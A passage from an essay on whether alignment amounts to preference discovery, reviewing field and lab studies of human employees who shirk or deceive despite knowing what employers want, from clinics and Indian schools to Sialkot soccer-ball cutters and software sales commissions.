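Overwork is a poor explanation for the know-do gap in these clinics. When the standardised patients arrived at the Chinese village clinics and township health centres, they found an average of about one other patient waiting, or fewer. In Senegal, health workers saw nine patients a day for around 11 minutes each, which is less than two hours of consultations. Kwan and colleagues report that in Nairobi, staff at busier clinics asked patients fewer questions, but staff at a given clinic asked as many on a crowded Monday as on a quiet Thursday. In Mumbai, though, patients whom researchers had randomly assigned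 to evening visits got worse care than those who came in the morning. Tiredness may be the reason, as with the packer at the end of a long shift.

Missing supplies explain more of the gap in some places than in others. Chinese township centres with an X-ray machine and someone to run it managed 46 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 28 per cent at other centres. But doctors without a machine could have referred their patients, and often did not. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues found similar results when they analysed only clinics that had the medicine in stock.

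Patients' wishes pose the most serious difficulty for the argument. In *What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues (2024) investigated why health workers in India so seldom give oral rehydration salts, a cheap and effective treatment. They found that prescribing rose by 27 percentage points when standardised patients said they wanted the salts. They estimate that 42 per cent of the under-prescribing comes from health workers' belief that patients do not want the salts, 6 per cent from running out of stock and 5 per cent from the profit on other medicines, which leaves almost half unexplained.

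That belief was mostly false. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues recount that most of the parents and other carers in the Indian surveys said they preferred the salts. A health worker who knows the guideline but withholds the salts for this reason is in the "knows and doesn't do" cell. He knows what the health authorities want but is wrong about what the family wants. Asking the family would correct the error, and asking is a form of preference discovery. Some cases in this cell therefore support the claim that alignment is preference discovery, even though the cell seems to be the strongest evidence against it.

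The test may exaggerate what people know. An imaginary patient never refuses an X-ray or worries about the fare to the hospital, and the Chinese interviewers told doctors that the patient would follow any instructions. Reading out a list of treatments, as in the DRC, makes the right answer easier still. In the DRC, 95 per cent chose fluids for dehydration, against 64 per cent in Nigeria, where the questions were open. Part of the DRC's know-do gap for dehydration may therefore consist of people who could recognise the treatment but would not have thought of it unprompted. But people probably performed better than usual while being observed, which would hide some failures.

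### Whether the guideline is what the employer wants

All these researchers measure conduct against a clinical guideline, which is only a proxy for what an employer wants, and sometimes a bad one. Kwan and colleagues describe research in Beijing, where hospitals had responded to budget cuts by giving doctors a share of pharmacy sales. Standardised patients presented with a viral sore throat, which antibiotics do not cure. Doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 85 per cent of visits, but in only 14 per cent when the patient said he would buy his medicine elsewhere. These doctors broke the guideline, but their hospitals paid them to sell medicine, so they may have been serving their employer faithfully at the patient's expense.

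Professionals may also think a guideline was not meant for them. Ethiopian physicians had the largest know-do gap in Gage and colleagues' sample, scoring 51 per cent in the test and 33 per cent in practice. But their training does not formally cover the guidelines for sick children, which are considered in Ethiopia a tool for less qualified staff. Physicians are expected to use their judgement. Some of their apparent slackness may therefore reflect a belief, right or wrong, that they do not have to follow the guidelines.

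Most people in China with a two-week cough do not have tuberculosis, so a doctor could reasonably wait to see if the patient got better. Sylvia and colleagues consider this explanation, but it accounts less well for the doctors as a group, because only 11 per cent asked the patient to come back and what they did varied too much to look like a common policy.

It is hard to imagine any employer wanting some of these failures. In Nigeria, health workers prescribed no malaria drug to nearly half the children they had themselves diagnosed with malaria, which Clarke-Deelder and colleagues find "very puzzling". For dehydration, health workers usually told the family to give the child more to drink, and may have thought that was enough in mild cases. But only 12 of the 33 children diagnosed with severe dehydration got rehydration solution or a drip.

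### When knowledge stays the same and conduct changes

Even after generous allowance for all of this, many health workers could state the recommended treatment but did not give it. The Chinese result is the hardest to explain away, because at least 45% of doctors knew an acceptable response and did not make it, even though a referral needs no equipment and the queue was short. The argument from firms depends on finding more than a handful of cases in which the same person knows what to do and does not comply, and the tuberculosis studies provide them. The studies do not show that these people were unwilling, because ruling out ignorance of the guideline still leaves habit, tiredness and false beliefs about patients as possible explanations, as well as self-interest.

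If ignorance of the guideline were the main cause, training should close the gap, but there is little sign that it does. Among health workers in the DRC and Nigeria who had passed the test, those who had taken the standard course on childhood illness were not significantly more likely to treat children correctly. Gage and colleagues found no significant association between such training and the know-do gap in Ethiopia. People who take a course may differ in other ways from those who don't, so a randomised trial is better evidence. Kwan and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained informal medical practitioners in India. Afterwards the practitioners managed more cases correctly but gave out just as many unnecessary medicines. A possible explanation is that they earned money from the medicines but gained nothing from managing cases incorrectly.

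The nearest thing to evidence of unwillingness comes from Indian doctors who work in both a public and a private clinic. Kwan and colleagues report that when standardised patients visited the same doctors in both clinics with the same complaints, the doctors were more likely to manage the case correctly in the private one. Their questioning and examinations were among the worst in the sample at the public clinic and among the best at the private one. Their medical knowledge was presumably the same in both. Kwan and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, but add that the clinics may also differ in resources, incentives and what doctors and patients expect of each other.

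## Shirking where the standard is known

An experiment can isolate the cause of a change in conduct better than a comparison between the Indian doctors' public and private clinics. Suppose an employer changes only how closely it checks its employees' work, or what it pays them for, while their knowledge of the standard stays the same. If their work then improves, they already knew enough to do better and had been *shirking*, which means giving less effort or care than they knew their employer expected.

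A supermarket manager might find that 60 out of 100 packers take milk from the back of the shelf on an ordinary evening. If she puts a camera over the shelf without saying anything new about dates, and the number rises to 85, at least 25 packers must have known what to do and not done it. She learns less about the other 75. The 15 who still take the front carton may not know the rule, may not have noticed the camera, or may not mind being caught. The 60 who followed the rule all along may have been conscientious, or afraid that she would walk past. To find out which, she would have to check less often than before and see who stopped.

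A packer who had thought the rule was a formality might also infer from the expense of the camera that the manager really cares about dates. He would then behave differently because he had learned more about what she wants, which is the explanation the experiment was supposed to rule out. So the test works best where nobody could be in doubt about the standard, or where the reward changes without any new message from the employer.

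Monitoring deters shirking only if employees learn, or guess, that the chance of detection has gone up. A camera has no deterrent effect if nobody knows about it. But employees could know that they are more likely to be caught without knowing any more about what the employer wants.

### False pledges at a call centre

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, tested what they call the "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk when they expect to gain more than they lose. Their subjects worked for a company that raised money by telephone. Callers earned more when they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to report pledges from people who had refused. To discourage this, the company rang some of the supposed donors back.

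The experiment varied how often false reports seemed to be detected. The company kept checking calls in the background, so the researchers could count the false reports that callers believed had gone undetected. Without that count, they could not have told whether callers were cheating less or just being caught less often.

A significant fraction of the callers cheated more when they were less likely to be caught, as the model predicts. They could hardly have misunderstood what the company wanted. A caller who has just heard someone refuse to give money knows he isn't supposed to record a pledge. The callers also knew that the company made telephone calls to catch false pledges, so they had little reason to think it didn't much mind them, even when their first few passed without comment.

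The company's pay scheme also rewarded the behaviour it was trying to prevent. With a flat wage, a caller would have had much less to gain from inventing a pledge. The experiment is therefore evidence about people whose employer had given them a reason to cheat, as many employers do when they reward something that employees can fake. We can't infer from it how the same people would have behaved without that incentive.

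### Teachers who did not come to school

A teacher who stays at home on a school day almost certainly knows that his employer wants him in class. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied small schools in rural India run by the non-governmental organisation Seva Mandir. A single teacher normally took the whole class, so there was no school when that teacher was absent.

In 57 of the 113 schools, chosen at random, the teacher received a camera that printed the date and time on each picture. A pupil photographed him with the class at the beginning and end of each day, and his pay depended on the number of days the photographs confirmed. He got 500 rupees for a month with ten or fewer confirmed days and another 50 rupees for each day beyond ten, so he got 1,000 for twenty days. Teachers in the comparison schools had a fixed salary of 1,000 rupees. Seva Mandir told them it could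 dismiss them for poor attendance, but it rarely did.

Researchers measured absence in both groups by visiting unannounced, so the result does not depend on the photographs. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent 42 per cent of the time, and those with cameras 21 per cent. Duflo and Hanna (2005), in *Monitoring Works*, had earlier put the figure for teachers with cameras at 22 per cent. The programme began to work as soon as Seva Mandir introduced it, and it included no training that could have taught teachers the value of attendance.

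The cameras and the new pay scheme were introduced together, so comparing schools cannot show which of them mattered. But one feature of the pay scheme helps to separate their effects. Suppose a teacher has come to school on only five days, with three working days left in the month. Even if he comes on all three, he will finish with eight and get 500 rupees, the same as if he stayed at home. On the first day of the next month the count returns to zero, and each day he attends again brings him closer to the days that earn extra money. His financial reason to go to school returns overnight, while the camera and his understanding of the job stay the same.

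Duflo and colleagues found that attendance among teachers in this position rose sharply at the start of the new month. Teachers who had already passed ten days, and so earned 50 rupees for every further day, showed no such jump. This comparison is about as close as field evidence comes to holding knowledge fixed. Duflo and colleagues also built a statistical model of the teachers' day-to-day choices, and again concluded that the teachers responded strongly to the money.

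Duflo and Hanna report that, when the schools were open, teachers in the two groups were equally likely to be teaching, and about the same number of pupils were present. The teachers in the camera schools were therefore not just turning up for the photographs and neglecting the lessons in between, as the examples of the teachers paid by test scores and the contractor rewarded for punctuality might have suggested. A year into the programme, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests and were 40 per cent more likely to gain admission to regular schools. In a school with one teacher, attendance was evidently a useful measure of what Seva Mandir wanted, though a crude one.

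Even with the cameras, teachers were absent about one day in five. Some of them will have been ill, or had to attend to something worth more to them than 50 rupees. The experiment supports describing only about half of the original 42 per cent absence rate as shirking, the half that disappeared when pay depended on attendance.

### Theft in restaurants

The callers and the teachers had their pay tied to the conduct in question. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied employees whose employers changed only the monitoring. They collected sales and theft data from 392 restaurants owned by five firms, all of which installed software that searches till records for signs of theft and reports them to managers. For example, a waiter might take cash for a drink, cancel the drink in the system and keep the money.

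The restaurants installed the software on different dates, though not in a random order. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change at a restaurant that had just installed it with the change over the same weeks at restaurants that had not yet done so. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything common to all the restaurants, such as a holiday or a recession. The comparison would be misleading if managers had installed the software first where theft was about to fall anyway. Pierce and colleagues consider the timing "plausibly exogenous", meaning that it was probably unrelated to what was happening at each site.

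Theft fell after the software was installed. *Cleaning House* attributes the effects mainly to changes in workers' behaviour rather than to managers replacing thieves with honest people. Largely the same workers, who had always known that the money in the till was not theirs, stole less when the software made them easier to catch.

Theft might also not have fallen as much as it seemed, since the software can count only the kinds it recognises, and a waiter who knew its methods could switch to others. The sales figures make this less likely. According to WashU's *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, a news item from the university where Pierce worked, revenue rose by about 7 per cent, much more than the identifiable theft had been worth, so the restaurants must have been selling more or recording more of their sales. Selling more also brings staff bigger tips, and Pierce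 and colleagues believe that honest earnings rose with revenue. They conclude that misconduct depends on how managers run a workplace as well as on the ethics of its staff.

The revenue figure is weaker evidence than the theft figure that staff fell short of a standard they already knew. Managers who studied the new reports may have learned who was good at selling and coached the others, whereas staff didn't need coaching to know that they shouldn't pocket the price of a drink.

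### Airline captains and fuel

The airline study, *The impact of management practices on employee productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020), varied the information employees received as well as the pressure on them. It took place at Virgin Atlantic, where captains have a good deal of freedom over how much fuel they use. Before departure, a captain can recalculate how much to load once he knows the aircraft's final weight. In the air, he can ask controllers for a better route or change speed. After landing, he can shut down an engine he doesn't need for taxiing.

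The airline wanted captains to do the calculation before every flight. In the 13 months before the study, they did it on 42 per cent of flights and taxied in with an engine shut down on 34 per cent, according to *Managerial Practices for Improved Productivity of Skilled Workers in the UK* from J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. Captains must put safety first, so they sometimes have a good reason to burn more fuel.

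The aircraft recorded what the captains did, so this was not a case of hidden action. *A new approach to an age-old problem* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2017), an earlier version of the study, explains that the captains' strong unions limited the airline's ability to pay them by results.

The researchers wrote to all 335 captains to say that they would be measuring these three practices. They had already assigned the captains at random to four groups, and for eight months in 2014 they treated them as follows:

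| Group | Captains | What they received after the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 85 | Nothing more |
| Feedback | 85 | A monthly report on how often they had carried out each practice |
| Targets | 81 | The same report, with a personal target for each practice and encouragement to meet it |
| Targets and charity | 84 | The same report and targets, with £10 to a charity of the captain's choice for each target met |

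The feedback told captains how they had been behaving rather than what the airline wanted. A captain might believe that he usually shut an engine down and be surprised to learn that he did so only one time in three. If that sort of mistake had been the main problem, feedback alone should have corrected it.

Feedback alone helped only a little. Gosnell and colleagues found that it increased engine shutdowns but made no difference to efficiency in the air. Captains with targets did significantly better than those who had feedback alone. According to J-PAL, their rate of engine shutdowns was almost 10 percentage points above the comparison group's, or 19 per cent more flights. They also flew more efficiently. Fuel calculations did not improve significantly more than the comparison group's, with or without targets.

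The targets were 25 percentage points above what each captain had achieved before. They probably worked by giving captains a reason to make the effort, with a number to aim at and a letter each month about whether they had reached it, rather than by teaching them how often the airline expected them to shut down an engine. Once the letters stopped, captains who had received feedback or targets flew no more efficiently than the comparison group, and they lost part of their advantage in taxiing. Had they simply learned what the airline expected, they would still have known it six months later.

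Adding the charity brought no detectable further improvement. A captain could earn only a small sum for his charity, at most £30 a month, so little can be inferred about the effect of a large bonus. Captains in the charity group reported 6.5 per cent higher job satisfaction than the comparison group, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weak.

### Captains who knew only that someone was measuring

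The largest change in the airline study came from the first letter. Gosnell and colleagues report that captains in the comparison group, who heard nothing more, flew efficiently and shut down engines nearly 50 per cent more often than before. By J-PAL's figures, the study avoided about 24,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which feedback, targets and charity added only about 4,300.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others because the airline's policies required the researchers to inform every captain. They could only compare the same captains before and after the letter, and other things may have changed around the same time. They did find that the captains' fuel efficiency had not been rising before the letter.

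The letter promised that the results would be anonymous and that the airline would not see individual responses. A captain who believed this had little to fear from a bad record, so the result may not be a textbook case of shirkers who improve when watched. The improvement may be no more than the Hawthorne effect that the health researchers tried to avoid.

The captains may instead have learned from the letter that the airline cared about fuel. Gosnell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their design cannot separate this from the effect of being observed. If this explanation is right, the biggest saving in the study came from telling employees what their employer wanted, which makes it an example of successful preference discovery. A captain could have known about the airline's campaign to cut carbon emissions, which had been running since 2007, and still supposed that nobody minded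 what he did with the engines on the way to the gate. The improvement partly outlasted the experiment, which is consistent with captains having learned what the airline wanted, but also with their having formed a habit. Since the study cannot tell the two explanations apart, the effect of the letter should not count as evidence for either side.

The comparison between feedback and targets does not have this weakness. Captains in all four groups had received the same letter, so they had the same information from it about the airline's priorities.

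### The employees who went on complying

The same evidence provides the best objection to the argument from firms. In the call centre, a "substantial proportion" of employees did not respond when the company changed how often it caught false reports, even though they could have made more money at less risk. Nagin and colleagues do not claim that the rational cheater model describes everyone, and their findings are hard to reconcile with the view that only surveillance keeps employees honest.

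In the other studies, too, some people did what was wanted under little pressure. The Indian teachers in the comparison schools came to work 58 per cent of the time, although they had a fixed salary and almost no risk of dismissal. Captains shut down an engine on a third of flights when nobody had asked them to account for it. The workplaces are also a biased sample. Restaurants that buy software to detect theft probably have more theft than most, and an organisation that gives its teachers cameras already suspects that they are staying at home. In a random selection of jobs, the share of people who shirk when they can might be much smaller.

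Nagin and colleagues found that employees who thought the company generally treated them unfairly or did not care about them were more inclined to take advantage when the monitoring slackened. That pattern would be odd if the employees who did not respond had merely failed to notice that the company was catching fewer false reports. Still, not all of those employees were necessarily loyal. Some may have missed the change, cheated at the same rate throughout, or been unwilling to risk dismissal at any rate of detection.

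In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), Herbert Simon argued that economists' theories of self-interest, contracts and monitoring could explain why employees do the minimum, but that the more important fact is that so many do far more. Employers cannot specify most jobs in enough detail to enforce them. If employees did only what the rules required, the organisation would soon stop functioning, which is why unions sometimes work to rule as a form of industrial action. An organisation that runs well depends on employees using their initiative on its behalf, and rewards for measured performance cannot secure much of that initiative because nobody can measure it.

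Simon offered two main explanations, the first of which is authority. Someone who takes a job agrees, within limits, to let the employer's instructions settle what he does. When his manager asks him to write to one client before another, he usually treats the instruction as the starting point for his own decisions and thinks about how to carry it out, rather than about what he would gain by refusing. The condition for compliance set out earlier, which compares what an agent gains and loses by complying, therefore describes his behaviour badly unless an instruction is so burdensome or offensive that he starts to consider whether to obey it.

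The second explanation is identification. People come to say "we" of the organisation they work for, take pride in its successes and judge their own decisions by its goals. Simon traced this to an ordinary trait he called docility, the readiness to learn from others and accept what society teaches. Docile people do better on the whole, because most of what they are taught is useful to them and they could never discover it for themselves. But they cannot check whether each lesson benefits them, so they also absorb some, perhaps including loyalty to an employer, that benefit the group at their expense.

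On this account, pay and promotion still matter, but they are not the main reason organisations work. Simon's evidence was mostly general observation of how people behave at work. The four field studies measured what happened when incentives changed. Neither he nor the studies measured how much of people's effort came from identification and how much from incentives. If a teacher comes to school on 58 days in 100 for a fixed salary and on 79 with a bonus, the extra 21 days are due to the programme. The first 58 may be due in large part to loyalty, to a sense of duty towards the children, or to a fear of losing the job, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

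### When control backfires

If Simon is right that loyalty accounts for much of employees' compliance, an employer who monitors them closely may damage that loyalty. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this with a laboratory game in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). The principal first decides whether to leave the agent free or to impose a minimum, which is 10 points in one version of the game. The agent, who starts with 120 points, then decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. A selfish agent would give only the minimum, or nothing if left free.

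Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points on average if she left them free and between 17 and 18 if she did not. Many of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom. If all the agents were selfish, the minimum would benefit the principal, because she would get 20 points instead of none. It did raise the contributions of the most selfish agents, but the others reduced theirs by more.

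The example of the report writer shows how an employer could lose by this. Taking care requires effort that he counts as a loss of 10, and it gains the firm 40. With a weight of 0.3 on the firm's gain, he values that gain at 12, so he takes care without any supervision. Now the firm starts to check one report in ten and to dismiss anyone it catches being careless. He would mind dismissal as much as a loss of 40, so the threat adds 4 to his reasons for taking care. But he resents the threat, and if the weight he gives the firm's gain falls to 0.1, he values that gain at only 4. The total of 8 is less than 10, so he becomes careless, even though he knows just as well as before what the firm wants.

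Later experiments also found this reaction but cast doubt on its size. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 participants, using the low and middle levels of the minimum. Many agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but these losses were usually smaller than what the principal gained from selfish agents, so on average control did not do the harm that Falk and Kosfeld had found. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compared laboratory and internet participants and found that control was more effective online. The reaction seems to depend on who the people are and how they interact.

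The game also differs from most jobs because the agent has not agreed to give anything, so an agent who gives 23 points is being generous. A principal who sets a minimum treats that generosity as an obligation. A teacher has agreed to come to school, and a waiter has no right to the money in the till, so neither has much reason to take offence if the employer checks. In the four field studies, monitoring or rewards improved average conduct, and the captains in the charity group even seemed a little happier. Monitoring things that employees had been doing out of goodwill, such as staying late to help a colleague, might produce a result more like Falk and Kosfeld's.

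### What the loyal employees have besides knowledge

Simon, Falk and Kosfeld give good reasons to think that many people who know what their employer wants will do it unsupervised. This seriously weakens any claim that employees generally shirk when they can, but it does not show that knowing what an employer wants is enough to secure compliance.

Two callers at the fundraising company know equally well that a refusal is not a pledge. When the company begins to catch fewer false reports, one starts to invent pledges and the other carries on as before. Since both know the rule, knowledge cannot explain the difference. The second caller may be honest by habit, grateful to a company that has treated her well, or proud of the charities she raises money for. Each of these is a motive, and she would need some motive to stay honest however thoroughly the company had explained the rules.

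Someone who believes that alignment is preference discovery could answer that motives of this kind are common enough to take for granted. If nearly everyone an employer hires is docile in Simon's sense, then telling them what she wants is, in practice, enough to get it done. This is probably true in some workplaces, and a manager with a loyal and well-trained staff is right to spend her time explaining aims clearly rather than catching shirkers. But explaining is enough only because her staff already have the motive to act on what she tells them.

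Information can sometimes help to create a motive. A caller who hears how the charity spends its money may start to care about it, and Simon's docile employee adopts many goals because someone he respects has explained them. In these cases the agent learns of a goal and starts to pursue it at the same time. But the same talk would leave another caller unmoved, because the two callers already differed before they heard it.

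People can also lose such motives while still knowing what is wanted of them. The callers who thought badly of the company knew the rule about pledges as well as anyone, but they were the most likely to break it when checks became rarer. Better treatment might have led some of them to comply, but a clearer explanation of the rule would not have.

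## Deception by employees who understand what the owner wants

The callers who recorded pledges from people who had refused were deceiving the company as well as neglecting their work. The deception depended on their knowing that the company wanted pledges, since otherwise they would not have known what to invent.

Principals depend on agents for information as well as effort, and an agent who knows what the principal values also knows which reports will persuade or dissuade her. Suppose the owner of a workshop will buy a new machine if it cuts her costs by more than 5 per cent. Her foreman tests the machine and finds that it saves 8 per cent, but he would rather keep the old one. If he knows her threshold, he can tell her that it saves 4 per cent, which is too little to persuade her and close enough to the truth to be hard to disprove. If he doesn't know it, he might say 6 per cent and get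 the new machine anyway, or say that it saves nothing and make her suspicious. Explaining her aims to him more fully would therefore help him deceive her, although an honest foreman would use the same explanation to tell her that the machine was worth buying.

### A better way to cut pentagons

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a real case much like the foreman's, from the soccer-ball factories of Sialkot, Pakistan. They make about 30 million balls a year, most with 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. A cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather and brings down a hydraulic press, usually cutting out two panels at a time. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent of each sheet.

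The researchers paid a consultant $4,125 to find a cheaper method, without success. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, saw a video of a Chinese factory that cut pentagons in a different pattern, and he and an architect designed a die to match. With the new die, cutters could get 272 or more pentagons from a sheet, up from about 250. The researchers learned only later that mathematicians already had this pattern as the densest known packing of regular pentagons.

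The die reduced the median firm's leather costs for pentagons by nearly 7 per cent and its total costs by about 1 per cent, a worthwhile saving in an industry with average profit margins of 8 per cent. A firm that got the die free could typically recover the other costs of adopting it, such as new printing screens, in about three weeks.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and demonstrated it at each one until the firm's own cutter got 272 pentagons from a sheet. They gave another 18 firms cash of the same value and 79 firms nothing. They had planned to study how the die spread from the 35 firms to the rest. But after 15 months only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the 79 had also done so, with dies it had bought itself, which brought the total to six adopters among the 132 firms.

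### What the cutters stood to lose

More than 90 per cent of the firms paid a pure piece rate, so a cutter's income depended on how many panels he cut and not on how much leather he wasted. Cutters had to place the new die more carefully. The researchers later timed cutters who had practised with it for about a month and found that they took 27 per cent longer to cut a sheet of pentagons than was usual with the old die.

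Those figures allow a rough estimate of the conflict. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so a cutter who worked the same hours at the same rate would earn about 8 per cent less, a loss of $12 on monthly pay of about $150. Before he had practised, he might reasonably have feared a larger loss, of about $37 a month if pentagons took him twice as long. The owner of the median firm would save about $149 a month per cutter, even after paying for twice the time on pentagons. Under the earlier condition for compliance, a cutter who expected to lose $12 would have favoured the die if he gave the owner's gain a weight of at least one-twelfth, and one who expected to lose $37 would have needed a weight of at least a quarter.

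In early 2013 the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they were not using the die. Ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. The firm that eventually bought 40 dies of its own was one of the few that paid cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, so its cutters had much less to lose from working a little more slowly.

### "Only 2 to 4 extra panels"

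The researchers' field staff witnessed one outright lie. An owner told them that the die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, too few to be worth the change. They went without him to the cutting room, where the cutter got 279 pentagons from a sheet and told them he could get ten or twelve extra. When the owner came in and asked how many extra he could get, the cutter answered, "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner told him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he got 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

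The cutter's figure was low enough to make the die look pointless, but it still allowed for a small saving, which was easier to believe than none. To see that the figure would work, he had to know that the owner judged a die by the leather it saved. A longer explanation of why the owner wanted to save leather would therefore have told the cutter nothing new. The owner was deceived because he did not know how much leather the die saved.

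It is hard to say how many other cutters lied. In a later survey, ten of 22 owners said they had consulted their head cutter about whether to adopt the die. Three cutters had recommended it, and all three firms adopted it. Six had advised against it, and four of those firms did not. Some of the six may have been sincere, since nobody knew at first how quickly cutters would get used to the die. A cutter could also obstruct adoption without lying, by showing reluctance. Of the ten owners who had blamed unwilling cutters, only six said they had ever discussed the decision with the head cutter.

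### Why owners took the cutters' advice

An owner who pays piece rates should realise that his cutters have a reason to dislike a slow die. Atkin and colleagues explain why he might listen to them anyway with a model of *cheap talk*, the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make and bind nobody. In the model, the cutter knows what a new die can do and the owner doesn't. There are three possibilities:

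| The new die | Does the owner want it? | Does a cutter on piece rates want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, with the same waste | Yes | Yes |
| Slower, with the same waste | No | No |
| Slower, with less waste | Yes | No |

The cutter's opinion is useful because he and the owner disagree only about the die in the bottom row. If he recommends a die, it must be a faster one, and the owner should adopt it. If he advises against it, the owner cannot tell whether the die is worthless or saves leather but slows the cutter down. When worthless dies are much more common than dies that save leather, the owner does best to follow the advice, even though he will occasionally miss a good die.

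The cutters had earned some trust. In 1994 firms in Sialkot had begun to replace a die that cut one pentagon at a time with a much faster one that cut two. Of the 24 owners who answered a question about the change, 23 said their cutters had not resisted it, and all 14 who could remember how long adoption took said it was within six months. The researchers, however, were outsiders. Owners had watched a demonstration of the researchers' new die, but many apparently thought the people demonstrating it knew too little about the industry.

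In the model, cutters do not, strictly speaking, deceive the owner. An owner who reasons correctly knows that a cutter who calls a die bad may mean that it is bad only for cutters, so the owner remains ignorant but believes nothing false. Atkin and colleagues therefore avoid the word "misinform" when they discuss the theory and use it for the real factories, where an owner could believe that the die saved two to four panels when it saved ten or twelve.

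### Paying a cutter to demonstrate the die

In September 2013 the researchers began a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded the owners of 16 firms about the die and offered another demonstration. They did the same at the other 15 and also offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's wages each. To get the full amount, the employee had to show the owner within a month that he could use the new die or print its panels. A cutter had to get 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes.

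Two firms in the bonus group and three in the other had already adopted the die, which left 13 in each group that had not. Eight of the 13 in the bonus group accepted the offer, and five of those eight adopted the die within six months. None of the 13 in the other group adopted it in that time, though one did in the following six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 32 percentage points at first and by 27 about a year later. J-PAL's summary, also titled *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, and one passage of the paper give the share of firms that had already adopted the die as 13 per cent, but the paper's introduction gives 16 per cent, which matches five firms out of 31.

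With so few firms, a difference of five could be luck. To check, the researchers considered nearly 26 million ways they might have divided the firms between the groups, and calculated the difference each would have produced if the same firms had adopted the die whichever group they were in. No division would have produced a larger difference than the one they found in the first six months. The later result is less secure, because about 12 per cent of the divisions would have produced a larger difference on their stricter count of adopters.

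Another problem is that the researchers told only the owners in the bonus group why employees might resist the die. An owner who heard this might have stopped believing what his cutter told him, even if nobody had offered the cutter a bonus. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a third group whose owners received the explanation without the bonuses, but 31 firms were barely enough for two groups.

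Atkin and colleagues doubt that the bonuses raised adoption simply by covering the cost of switching. The payments came to only $320 per firm, including $50 for overheads, and the median firm stood to save about $413 every month. They estimate that a subsidy of that size would have raised adoption by no more than 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought it almost certain that the die did not work. They also think it unlikely that the money convinced owners that the researchers really believed in the die, because the researchers had been recommending it for more than a year, but they admit that this explanation is difficult to rule out.

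None of these explanations depends on the cutters learning what the owners wanted. The owner learned about the die from the demonstration and about his employees' interests from the talk about resistance. The bonus gave the cutter a reason to stop concealing what he could do.

If some cutters resisted because they wrongly assumed that their owners would never pay them extra for the slower work, a conversation could have removed that reason. At a firm that turned down the offer, the cutter said that the owner would not compensate him for the extra panels and that the bonus was not worth "all the tensions in future". He may have been right, but another owner said that he already paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees (about $1) a day for the slower work, and that it was "not a big deal".

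Such conversations hardly ever took place. Most cutters felt it was not their place to make suggestions about pay. The owners' most common reason for not offering an incentive was that workers would come to expect more incentives. Even if they had talked, a cutter would have needed a credible promise of a share in the savings, which would have changed what he stood to gain as well as what he knew. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*, Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says that owners who want truthful reports about new technology may need to make sure workers share in the benefits.

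### Machinists who hid how fast they could work

The cutters hid the value of an outsider's invention, but workers on piece rates have also long hidden how fast they can work. In a 1952 study, the sociologist Donald Roy described machinists who deliberately produced less than they could. They did not need to say anything false, because employers judge what is possible largely by what workers produce.

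Economists use the *ratchet effect* to explain why workers hide improvements from their employers. Suppose a machinist is paid 10 cents a piece and makes 100 pieces a day, earning $10. He then discovers a way to make 150. This would earn him $15 a day at first, but only $10.50 if the employer then cut the rate to 7 cents. If he expects the cut, he may prefer to keep making 100 pieces and take the rest of the day more easily. Atkin and colleagues cite a 1987 model by Robert Gibbons in which workers hide improvements for this reason, as long as the employer cannot commit to future rates.

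The machinist in this example knows that his employer wants more pieces for less money, so he keeps the employer from learning how fast he can work. A clearer statement of the employer's aims could only confirm his fear of a rate cut. He might work faster if the employer could make a binding commitment not to cut the rate.

Atkin and colleagues suggest that something like this may have contributed to the trouble in Sialkot. If most new methods save labour, an owner can encourage his workers to reveal them by never changing piece rates. But he then finds it hard to raise the rate for a die that saves leather but takes more time. Ten of 24 firms did not change their head cutter's wage over 13 months in which prices rose by 8.4 per cent.

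### Software salespeople and the end of the quarter

Salespeople often have a different kind of private information, about how much a customer would pay and when. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied how salespeople used this information at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large systems that companies run on. Kwak (2014), who had worked in the industry, reports in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that the data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. The average deal was worth about $350,000, after an average discount of more than 30 per cent.

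Commission rates in this industry usually rise steeply with a salesperson's total sales for the period. Managerial Econ's *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives an example of a quarterly scale that pays 2 per cent on sales of $100,000, 5 per cent on $500,000, 8 per cent on $1 million and as much as 25 per cent on $8 million. A salesperson on such a scale earns more by closing two deals in one quarter than by closing one in each of two quarters.

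Suppose the rate applies to everything she sells in a quarter, and she expects two orders of $600,000, one this quarter and one early in the next. If the orders come in separately, she earns 5 per cent on each, for a total of $60,000. If she offers the second customer 10 per cent off to sign now, she sells $1.14 million in one quarter and earns 8 per cent, or $91,200. The firm gives up $60,000 on the price and pays her another $31,200 to receive the second order a few weeks sooner.

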